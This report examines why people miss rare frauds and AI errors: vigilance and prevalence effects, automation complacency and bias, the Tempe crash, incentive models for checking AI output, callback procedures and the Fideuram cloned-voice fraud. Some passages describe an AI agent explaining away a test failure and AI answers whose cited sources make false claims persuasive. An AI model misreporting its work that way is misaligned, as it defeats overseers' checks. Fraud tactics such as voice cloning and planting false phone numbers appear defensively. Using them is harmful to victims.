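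An in-house test with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips may therefore overstate how many fakes staff would catch at work. Suppose that staff catch 72 per cent of fakes in the test and wrongly flag 21 per cent of genuine clips, as people did in one of the video experiments. If their criterion shifted at work by as much as the radiologists' did, they would catch only about 56 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag about 11 per cent of genuine clips. Fraud is also likely to make up much less than 1 per cent of payment requests. In the earlier example, it made up 0.02 per cent (4 of 20,000).

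People also miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 messages in a simulated office job, where 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the lowest rate. Each person at that rate saw only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the attacks that get through as filters remove more of them.

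This is not a reason to weaken the filters, because a better filter still reduces total losses. When targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them but not usually a larger number. At Wolfe and colleagues' rates, people would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 images when half the images contained one, but only 3 of the 10 targets when 1 per cent did. However, it would be a mistake to assume that staff will still catch the same share of attacks.

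The rarity of each type of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference, since players had hardly seen the rarest items. It would also affect office staff, who may see clumsy phishing emails every week and still be unprepared for their first cloned voice.

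### How suspicious a clerk should be

Evans and colleagues point out that caution about rare events is usually sensible. It becomes a problem when a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any pair of costs. A person should flag an item if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine item, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

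and p is the base rate. With 4 frauds in 20,000 requests, the first term is 4,999. A clerk who simply wants to be right as often as possible treats the two errors as equally bad, and so needs evidence that favours fraud by 4,999 to one. At a d' of 1.5, that clerk would flag practically nothing and still be right about 99.98 per cent of requests.

If a false alarm costs $15 in staff time and a missed fraud costs $500,000, β is about 0.15, so the clerk should flag a request unless the evidence favours its being genuine by about seven to one. At the same d', this would catch 98 per cent of the frauds but also flag 70 per cent of the genuine requests. No one can realistically be expected to stay that suspicious while raising more than 3,500 false alarms for every fraud caught.

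If staff flag 60 per cent of frauds and 10 per cent of genuine requests, the more plausible rates from the previous section, checking the false alarms and losing the missed frauds would cost about $830,000 a year. Checking every request at $15 each would cost $300,000. That assumes the check never fails, but checking every request would still cost less even with a good many failures.

### Whether the laboratory results apply at work

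Critics have long argued that vigilance experiments are too artificial to guide the design of real jobs. Mackie wrote in 1987 that laboratory findings do not always carry over to working conditions. Peter Hancock, who also worked on the email experiment, argued in 2013 that researchers partly create the decrement by forcing people to do tedious tasks they would never choose.

Some experiments support the critics. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes studies in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to office work, giving participants 1.5 seconds to judge whether a column of three-digit readings came from a normal or an abnormal source.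 Lapses became more common, but people's estimates became more precise, and performance changed only modestly overall.

Sharpe and colleagues (2026) defend the older findings, arguing that the vigilance problem "has not been solved". They accept that experience, feedback and task structure affect how far performance falls. But they cite a review, also led by Sharpe, of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work, in which performance consistently declined within 5 to 15 minutes. Experienced lifeguards' performance declined too.

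The paper makes a stronger case that performance often falls in real jobs than it does for how much it falls. It claims that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, because effect sizes in the review often exceeded 0.70. But these effect sizes are partial eta squared, which leaves out other sources of variation, such as stable differences between people, so a value of 0.70 can come from a small drop that nearly everyone shows. The paper also suggests that attention has a fixed biological limit, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

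The objection has less force against the prevalence effect, because Evans and colleagues measured it among specialists doing their normal work.

### Clerks and monitoring rooms

In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal is brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, and the same is true of a payment request. A company with 20,000 requests a year handles about 80 each working day, often among several clerks who do other work in between, so a clerk does not watch a display for hours. For these clerks, the rarity of deception is a bigger problem than time on task. A live call is a partial exception because an odd pause or phrase is gone in a second, but most calls are short.

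A monitoring-room operator, such as one watching live fraud alerts, faces both problems. The alerts arrive at a pace someone else sets, and few are real attacks. A person watching an AI system work can be in the same position, and the system's usual reliability adds a further problem, which the next section covers.

### Breaks, rotation and shorter watches

The evidence for breaks is old but fairly consistent. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock-like display while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer targets and responded more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Also in 1958, McCormack found that people responded faster again after an interruption at 40 minutes, and that longer interruptions helped more.

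Regular feedback can also reduce the decline in sensitivity during a task. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute task with or without regular feedback on their performance. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Such feedback is hard to give in a real monitoring room because nobody knows at the time which attacks the operator has missed.

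Shorter watches help less than you might expect, because much of the decline in detection comes early. Suppose the detection rate falls steadily by 10 percentage points over the first half hour and then stays level, and that a break restores it completely.

| Length of watch | Average loss in detection |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8.75 points |
| 30 minutes | 5 points |
| 15 minutes | 2.5 points |

Cutting a two-hour watch to half an hour would therefore recover less than four points. That is worthwhile where breaks are easy to arrange, but it is small compared with the 18-point difference in misses between the clinic and the study session.

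Rotation, in which operators swap tasks at fixed times, should work similarly if the new task is different enough. Sharpe and colleagues recommend it but note that it still needs testing in realistic conditions. They add that there is no agreed limit on how long a person should monitor continuously. Until there is one, organisations could sensibly start with a short interruption every few minutes and a change of task after 15 to 30 minutes, then adjust these intervals based on their own results.

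### Reducing the effect of rarity

The prevalence effect is harder to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that did not work in earlier experiments, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Delaying a payment can leave time for a check, but these results suggest that it will not by itself make anyone look more carefully. Having two people search gave mixed results, which matters for dual authorisation. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity still had the stronger influence.

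The most successful method is to add more targets. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told participants afterwards where each target was, participants found more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but raised false alarms.

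The added displays increased the share with a target from 10 to 25 per cent, which no payments department could copy. A company with 4 frauds among 20,000 requests a year would have to plant about 200 fakes to raise the rate to even 1 per cent, and the radiologists still missed 30 per cent of cancers at that rate. Becker and colleagues also found that the added targets helped only when they closely resembled the real ones, so practice with ordinary phishing emails probably does little to help staff notice a cloned voice. A later section discusses other uses of seeded tests.

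## Allowing for the effect of reliable automation on the person checking it

Suppose that software stops 95 of every 100 fraudulent payment requests and a clerk checks whatever gets through. The clerk will probably catch a smaller share of the frauds they see than they would without the software, so a designer who measures the clerk's catch rate without it will probably overestimate the rate with it. People miss a larger share of frauds when frauds are rarer, and the clerk also learns to trust the software. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable.

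### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), wrote about factories and flight decks where computers had taken over most of the control. Designers often automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, including watching the automation. The company expects the operator to notice when the computer is wrong, even though it installed the computer to do the work better than the operator could.

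If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A clerk is in much the same position when fraud software rates a payment "low risk", because the clerk cannot redo the calculation.

Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose skills they do not use, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and she worried that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

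Her paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Relying on Mackworth's work, she called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. That is too strong, since detection in such tasks usually declines without disappearing. Plants often made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making a clerk type in the account number from a supplier's file is therefore much safer if the software compares it with the number on the invoice and blocks a mismatch.

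### How steady reliability affects monitoring

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account by the same team, describes the method in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges for faults. The system corrected most faults, and participants had 10 seconds to catch any it missed.

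Each 10-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. In the constant-reliability group, the system caught 14 faults in every block for half the people and 9 in every block for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9. On average, both groups had the same number of missed faults to find.

The groups differed significantly in every block except the first. After the fourth block, people in the variable group caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

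Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This matters because payments clerks and engineers nearly always have other work to do while they supervise an automated system.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 faults or 9. Each half had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Even the better system failed twice every 10 minutes, which would be far too often for a fraud filter. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they did not test this.

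### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means following a system's advice, or failing to act when it gives none, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that told them when something needed a response. The researchers explained that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

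An error of omission is a failure to act because the system has given no warning. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had just the gauges. An error of commission is doing what the system wrongly recommends. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

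Given these figures, a designer's estimate could be far off. Suppose an aid reports 95 per cent of 10,000 events and people act on every report. If they caught 97 per cent of the remaining 500, as the designer assumed, they would miss 15. If they caught 59 per cent, they would miss 205. Without the aid, they would miss 300 by catching 97 per cent of all the events, so the aid still helps, but much less than the designer expected.

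An aid helps far more when people are poor at the task. Staff who catch 60 per cent of cloned voices would miss 4,000 out of 10,000. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of the same 10,000 would leave only 500 undetected, even if the staff behind it caught none.

Complacency and bias are easy to confuse. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat them as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Complacency concerns how much a person checks and appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, while bias concerns the decision the person reaches. An engineer who never opens the test results because an AI agent's reports have always been right is complacent. An engineer who opens them, sees a failure and accepts the agent's explanation that it does not matter may be showing bias. Logging who opens the results would reveal the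 first engineer's problem but not the second's.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent bias.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Recent medical experiments use something much closer to the AI systems that office staff now rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

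| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a real product should be wrong much less than 30 per cent of the time, though its rarer errors might be harder to notice.

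Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a language model in a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse, by 14 percentage points in the 2025 preprint. Some of that gap may exist because correct advice helped the first group, since the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT. The trial does show that the course did not make physicians immune to AI's mistakes.

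Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured unaided performance by first asking 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone. They then showed the physicians an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the system's help.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. Even so, the result suggests that a link to a log or document in an AI report can make a false claim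 more persuasive if the reviewer does not read the source carefully enough.

People can also trust machines too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring and collaborators on several hundred radiologists. The AI tool alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight. An organisation therefore needs to measure how its own staff respond to a particular system, since they may ignore good warnings as well as accept bad advice.

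### Whether people lose the skill to check

A person who still wants to check an automated system may no longer be able to do it well. The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced endoscopists at Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, 1,443 in total, and compared those from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

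The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The Polish result could have other explanations. The researchers did not assign patients at random to procedures with and without AI, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much skill. The endoscopists may instead have become used to waiting for the tool to point things out. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, because a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss. The Polish result is a good reason to test people without their AI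 tools from time to time, but it is not enough to predict how much skill they will lose.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a model of how much practice would prevent such a loss. The share of cases that people must handle themselves is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people need to handle 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. The required share rises because a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from.

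No company would buy an AI system and then do 99 per cent of the work by hand. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because people also keep up their skills by working on ordinary cases and can practise on collections of past failures. Bainbridge suggested, more realistically, that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator.

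### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own system was in control. It had also programmed that system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, which left the operator as the last safeguard during that second.

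The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash.

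The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. But it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it seldom reviewed the video it recorded of its operators.

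Watching a phone while responsible for a moving car is worse than an ordinary lapse of attention, so the case is weak evidence of how a conscientious operator would have done. Uber's mistake was to rely on the operator being conscientious. It had one person spend hours watching a car that usually drove itself, with almost nothing to do, and had no effective way to check whether that person was still watching.

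### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that researchers are too quick to accuse people of complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look most often at those that are likely to fail or would do the most harm, and only rarely at a very reliable system. Even someone who did this perfectly would miss some failures that happened between looks. To prove complacency, researchers therefore need to show that the person looked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

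The same reasoning applies to a clerk. Suppose that a careful check costs $2 in time and effort and catches 80 per cent of the AI's errors, and that each error that gets through costs the company $10,000. A check is worthwhile if

0.8 × p × $10,000 > $2

where p is the AI's error rate. That is true whenever the AI makes more than one error in 4,000 items. Below that rate, skipping the check is the sensible choice.

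The objection partly applies to the 1993 experiment, because the researchers had told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But the variable group had the same instructions as the constant group and caught many more failures without doing significantly worse at the other tasks, so the constant group could apparently have looked at the gauges more often with little harm to those tasks. The objection is even weaker in the Tempe case, where a hazard could appear within seconds and kill someone.

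The argument matters to a company mainly because it affects the remedy. If clerks skip checks out of habit, reminders and practice might help. If they have correctly worked out that they will almost never find anything, the company has to change what they gain from checking.

### Why careful checking becomes expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School examined this problem in an economic model in 2025. They call their finding the human-AI contracting paradox. In the model, an employer cannot see how carefully a worker checks the AI's output and can base pay only on whether the final result is correct. As the AI improves, the result is nearly always correct whether or not the worker checks it, so the employer has to offer an ever larger bonus to make checking worth the effort.

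The figures from the clerk example show how quickly this happens. Careful checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8p, so a bonus of R for each correct result will persuade the clerk to check only if

0.8 × p × R ≥ $2, or R ≥ $2.50 / p

| AI error rate (p) | What a check saves the company | Bonus needed for each correct item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 | $25 |
| 1% | $80 | $250 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $2,500 |

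At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check costs the clerk $2 and saves the company $8, so both could gain if the company paid for the check directly. But a bonus for correct results would cost the company about $2,500 an item. With these numbers, the bonus is worthwhile only at error rates above about 1.8 per cent. According to Wharton's summary of the research, a rational company might respond by delaying the AI, accepting its occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

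Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. With a simple bonus for accuracy, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated bonuses may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

The proof assumes that pay cannot be negative. An employer who could fine the clerk $2,500 for every error would not need to pay a large bonus, although few people would accept such a job. The threat of dismissal works a little like a fine, and many people check carefully out of professional pride, so the true cost is probably lower than the model implies. Wharton says that professional norms alone are not enough, but that conclusion comes from theory, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that the role of incentives in work with AI is largely unexplored.

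The problem also depends on the employer being unable to see the effort. A phone log shows whether a clerk made a callback, so the company can require one and pay for the time, but no log can show how hard an engineer thought about an AI agent's report.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known AI errors in the work and paying a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. Suppose the company plants errors in 2 per cent of items and pays $125 for each correction. A clerk who checks carefully will catch 80 per cent of the planted errors and earn an average of $2 an item, enough to cover the effort. These earnings stay the same however good the AI becomes.

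The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary items. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That risk should be smaller if the company tells workers that it plants errors, as Yin and colleagues assume, and afterwards tells them which errors were planted.

Companies can also make checking easier. Cutting the effort from $2 to $1 would halve every bonus in the table. Wharton reports that Cachon recommends faster and easier inspection, and that he values people who know which tasks an AI handles well. For example, if engineers know that an agent tends to fail on database changes, they can spend more of their checking time on those.

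### Remedies with evidence behind them

Varying the automation's reliability had a large effect in the 1993 experiment, but companies shouldn't regularly weaken a fraud filter to keep staff alert. Occasionally handing the task back to people is more practical. When Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a similar flight simulation in 1996, people who had spent 10 minutes watching the gauges themselves caught more of the automation's later failures. A payments team could do something similar by assessing a batch of requests each week without seeing the software's scores, while the software still blocks anything it rates as dangerous.

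Showing people real failures during training also helps. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. Telling people that a system can fail appears to do less, since Skitka's students knew their aid was imperfect and still followed it.

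Making people decide before they see the machine's answer may also help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It is far from a complete solution, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. Because they all answered first, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. Answering first does at least leave a record of the person's own judgement, which an employer can compare with the final decision.

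The newest remedy tested in a randomised trial is a warning attached to each piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it containing deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each answer, based on scores from three other language models. That group did 7.6 percentage points better (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

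The trial does not show which part of the warning helped. The coloured rating is another automated system for people to trust. If all three models miss an error, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than no rating. A company that adopts such ratings should test staff on cases where the rating is wrong, and do so after several weeks of normal use, when they have had time to start relying on it.

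## Setting up a callback procedure

A company that cannot rely on its clerks to notice a fake can still have them confirm risky requests by phone. But this check can easily become weaker, for example if the clerk calls a number the attacker supplied, and the company may not find out until the money is gone.

In a September 2024 notice on business email compromise, the FBI told companies to verify changes in account information through a second channel. In May 2025, it warned of AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior officials, and advised recipients to find the supposed sender's number independently and call it. A video call is not an adequate substitute, because criminals may have tools that generate synthetic audio and video to answer live identity checks, as FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, noted in November 2024.

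U.S. Bank tells staff to take the callback number from an official source or an internal directory. It suggests politely ending the first call by saying that they will reply "through official channels". It also lets them confirm a request by company email, which is a mistake if the attacker has broken into the mailbox.

### The procedure in order

General advice leaves a company to settle most of the details. The steps below are one way to do so.

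1. List the requests that always need a call. Use facts that a clerk can read off the request, such as a new payee, changed bank details, an order from outside the usual invoicing system or an amount above a set limit. An attacker who learns the limit can split a payment, so apply it to the total sent to each payee over a month. Urgency should not be the only trigger, because a patient attacker can avoid sounding urgent.

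2. Take the number from a record that existed before the request arrived. For a supplier this could be the signed contract, and for an executive the staff directory. Never use a number from the message, an attached letter or a linked website. If the number on file changed recently, use the older one.

3. Have a colleague make the call. Someone who has not dealt with the requester has not heard the story and has less reason to feel awkward about checking it. The colleague must dial out. An incoming call never counts, even if the right name appears on the screen, because callers can fake the number that a phone displays.

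4. Ask the person to state the payee, the amount and the last digits of the account. A supplier whose invoice a criminal has altered would honestly answer yes to "Did you send us an invoice?" Then ask whether the request began with them. If somebody else asked them to make it, call that person too, and continue until you reach whoever started it.

5. Record the call before the payment can go ahead. The entry should give the time, the number dialled, the source of the number, the date that source last changed, who answered and what they confirmed. The payment system should refuse to release money without an entry. Someone should also compare a sample of entries with the phone log, since a clerk in a hurry can fill in a form without calling anyone.

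6. If nobody answers, try another number on file or wait. Only a named person with no part in the request, such as the head of internal audit, may waive the call, and must give the reason in writing. Nobody may waive it for their own request, whatever their rank.

The work is manageable if the list of triggers is short. The company in the earlier example handles 20,000 requests a year. If one in 20 needed a call, its staff would make 1,000 calls a year, or about four each working day. At 15 minutes each, the calls would take 250 hours, half the time staff would need to review false alarms if their colleagues flagged whatever looked suspicious.

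### Why a perfect fake does not defeat it

Voice cloning doesn't change who answers when the company calls a number it already had. A clerk who fully believes the request can therefore still stop the fraud by making that call.

A callback procedure can still depend on human judgement. Rules that require a call for "unusual" payments or "when in doubt" share this weakness, because staff must decide when they apply. The clerk may also have to choose between several phone numbers, one of which came from a recent email.

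Excuses for skipping the call are harder to deal with because they could be true. The requester may say that the director is on a plane, the deal is confidential, or the supplier's switchboard is out of order. A clerk who weighs up these excuses is back to judging whether a story sounds plausible. It is safer to hold the payment until someone has made the call, whatever the excuse.

### The Fideuram case

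In February 2026, fraudsters obtained about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud in September. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) largely retell that report, so they do not independently confirm it. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relied on two sources of its own. Williams (2026) gives the most detailed account in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, citing a seizure decree from a Milan court, but some of the details need confirmation.

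The fraud began when Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers to complete an international deal. Il Post reports that he mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. In Williams' version, he said he wanted to buy a foreign bank in secret and use Fideuram to avoid a leak. Neither the request nor the amount seemed absurd, since Fideuram manages about €450 billion. According to Williams, the message didn't come from the number Molesini had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references persuaded him.

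Molesini then took a call from someone who seemed to be the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. He knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice, which the fraudsters had cloned. The real lawyer was not involved. Emails that looked like the firm's listed the companies and accounts to pay. Williams adds that Molesini received a confidentiality agreement to sign, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

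Molesini, the chairman, told the head of finance to make the transfers. Williams reports that the head of finance had also received a WhatsApp message, in which someone posing as the company's chief executive said Molesini would be in touch about urgent and confidential payments. Reuters, il Giornale and Il Post do not mention this message. If Williams is right, the fraudsters had prepared both men, and Molesini's genuine request seemed to confirm the false message.

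Williams gives these dates and sums for the transfers. The amount for 24 February is the total less the other two.

| Date | Transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | Company account at Banco BPI, Portugal | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | about €47.6 million |
| 25 February | 4 | Account at Bank of China, Hong Kong | €42.57 million |
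| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

By these figures, more than half the money went first to Portuguese companies, although Reuters and il Giornale say it went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

The accounts also differ on who raised the alarm. Il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal controls, and Reuters reports that the bank quickly detected irregularities. According to Williams, Portugal's Banco BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the transfers looked suspicious, and internal checks then exposed the fraud. These versions are compatible if Banco BPI's warning prompted the internal checks. The first money had left two days before that warning.

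Little else is public about the bank's checks. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters. In their articles on the case, Reuters, il Giornale and Il Post did not say whether Fideuram required a callback, whether anyone made one, or what the head of finance checked before paying. The case is therefore not evidence that a proper callback failed, because the bank may not have required one for the chairman's requests, or people may have ignored the rule.

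Reports of the missing sum range from €36 million to €39.5 million. Reuters' sources said the bank had recovered roughly €53 million and about €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. A later article, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), put the recovered money at €59 million, which is consistent with €36 million missing. The €39.5 million figure appears in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* and in Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a report by the news site Open.

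The higher figure has better support, because Williams accounts for nearly all the money. Fideuram got back the €42.57 million sent to Hong Kong, and the authorities blocked €13.1 million in Portugal, leaving about €39.5 million. Fideuram's half-year accounts contain a €38 million charge. Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), an excerpt from the newspaper La Verità, links this charge to the fraud. The charge is close to the higher figure but does not confirm it, since a company may expect to recover more money later.

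Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters' sources.

### How a false confirmation replaced a real one

Everything that seemed to confirm the deal to Molesini came from the fraudsters. A lawyer he knew had called him, the paperwork matched the story, and his head of finance had apparently heard about the deal from someone else. The lawyer's call probably did the most damage because, like the video call at Arup, it seemed to be an independent check.

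If Williams is right about the unfamiliar number, Molesini could have checked by calling Messina on the number he knew. The same false pairing of executive and lawyer appears in the alleged $129 million fraud mentioned earlier, so companies should not accept a lawyer's call in place of the executive's own confirmation.

A callback from the finance department to the chairman would not have been enough. Molesini would have answered his own phone and truthfully said that he wanted the payments made. Only the question in step 4, about where the request began, would have led the caller to Messina.

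Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds on banks that involved cloned voices, according to il Giornale. In one, a bank manager allegedly authorised about €24 million in May 2026. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. The authorities have recovered part of the money in both cases and have not yet linked the three investigations. These cases suggest that experience in finance does little to protect people from a well-prepared fraudulent request.

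### Other ways a callback fails

Apache, a US oil company, made a callback in 2013 but still lost money because the number it rang belonged to the attacker. Someone claiming to work for its supplier Petrofac had phoned to ask for a change of bank account. Apache asked for a formal request and received an email with a letter on Petrofac's letterhead. An employee rang the number on the letter, the person who answered confirmed the change, and Apache paid about $7 million into the criminals' account.

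A more patient attacker can get a false number into the company's own files. Posing as the supplier's accounts manager, the attacker writes to say that the office has moved and has a new phone number. Nobody worries, because the message does not ask for money. A month later, a request for new bank details arrives, and the clerk calls the number on file, which is now the attacker's. To prevent this, the company should confirm a change of contact details by calling the old number.

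Attackers can also divert a call to a genuine number. They may persuade a mobile operator to move the number to a SIM card they hold, or break into an office phone system and switch on call forwarding. A clerk who follows the procedure correctly will then reach the attacker, who can answer in a cloned voice. A second number on file, preferably a landline or switchboard, makes this harder. For very large payments, meeting in person may be worth the trouble.

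Deceivers use secrecy and urgency to persuade people not to call at all. Secrecy keeps people from asking colleagues who might know that the deal is false, and urgency leaves no time to find those colleagues. Some genuine deals are also secret and urgent, so a company should name in advance a few people whom staff may always contact about such deals.

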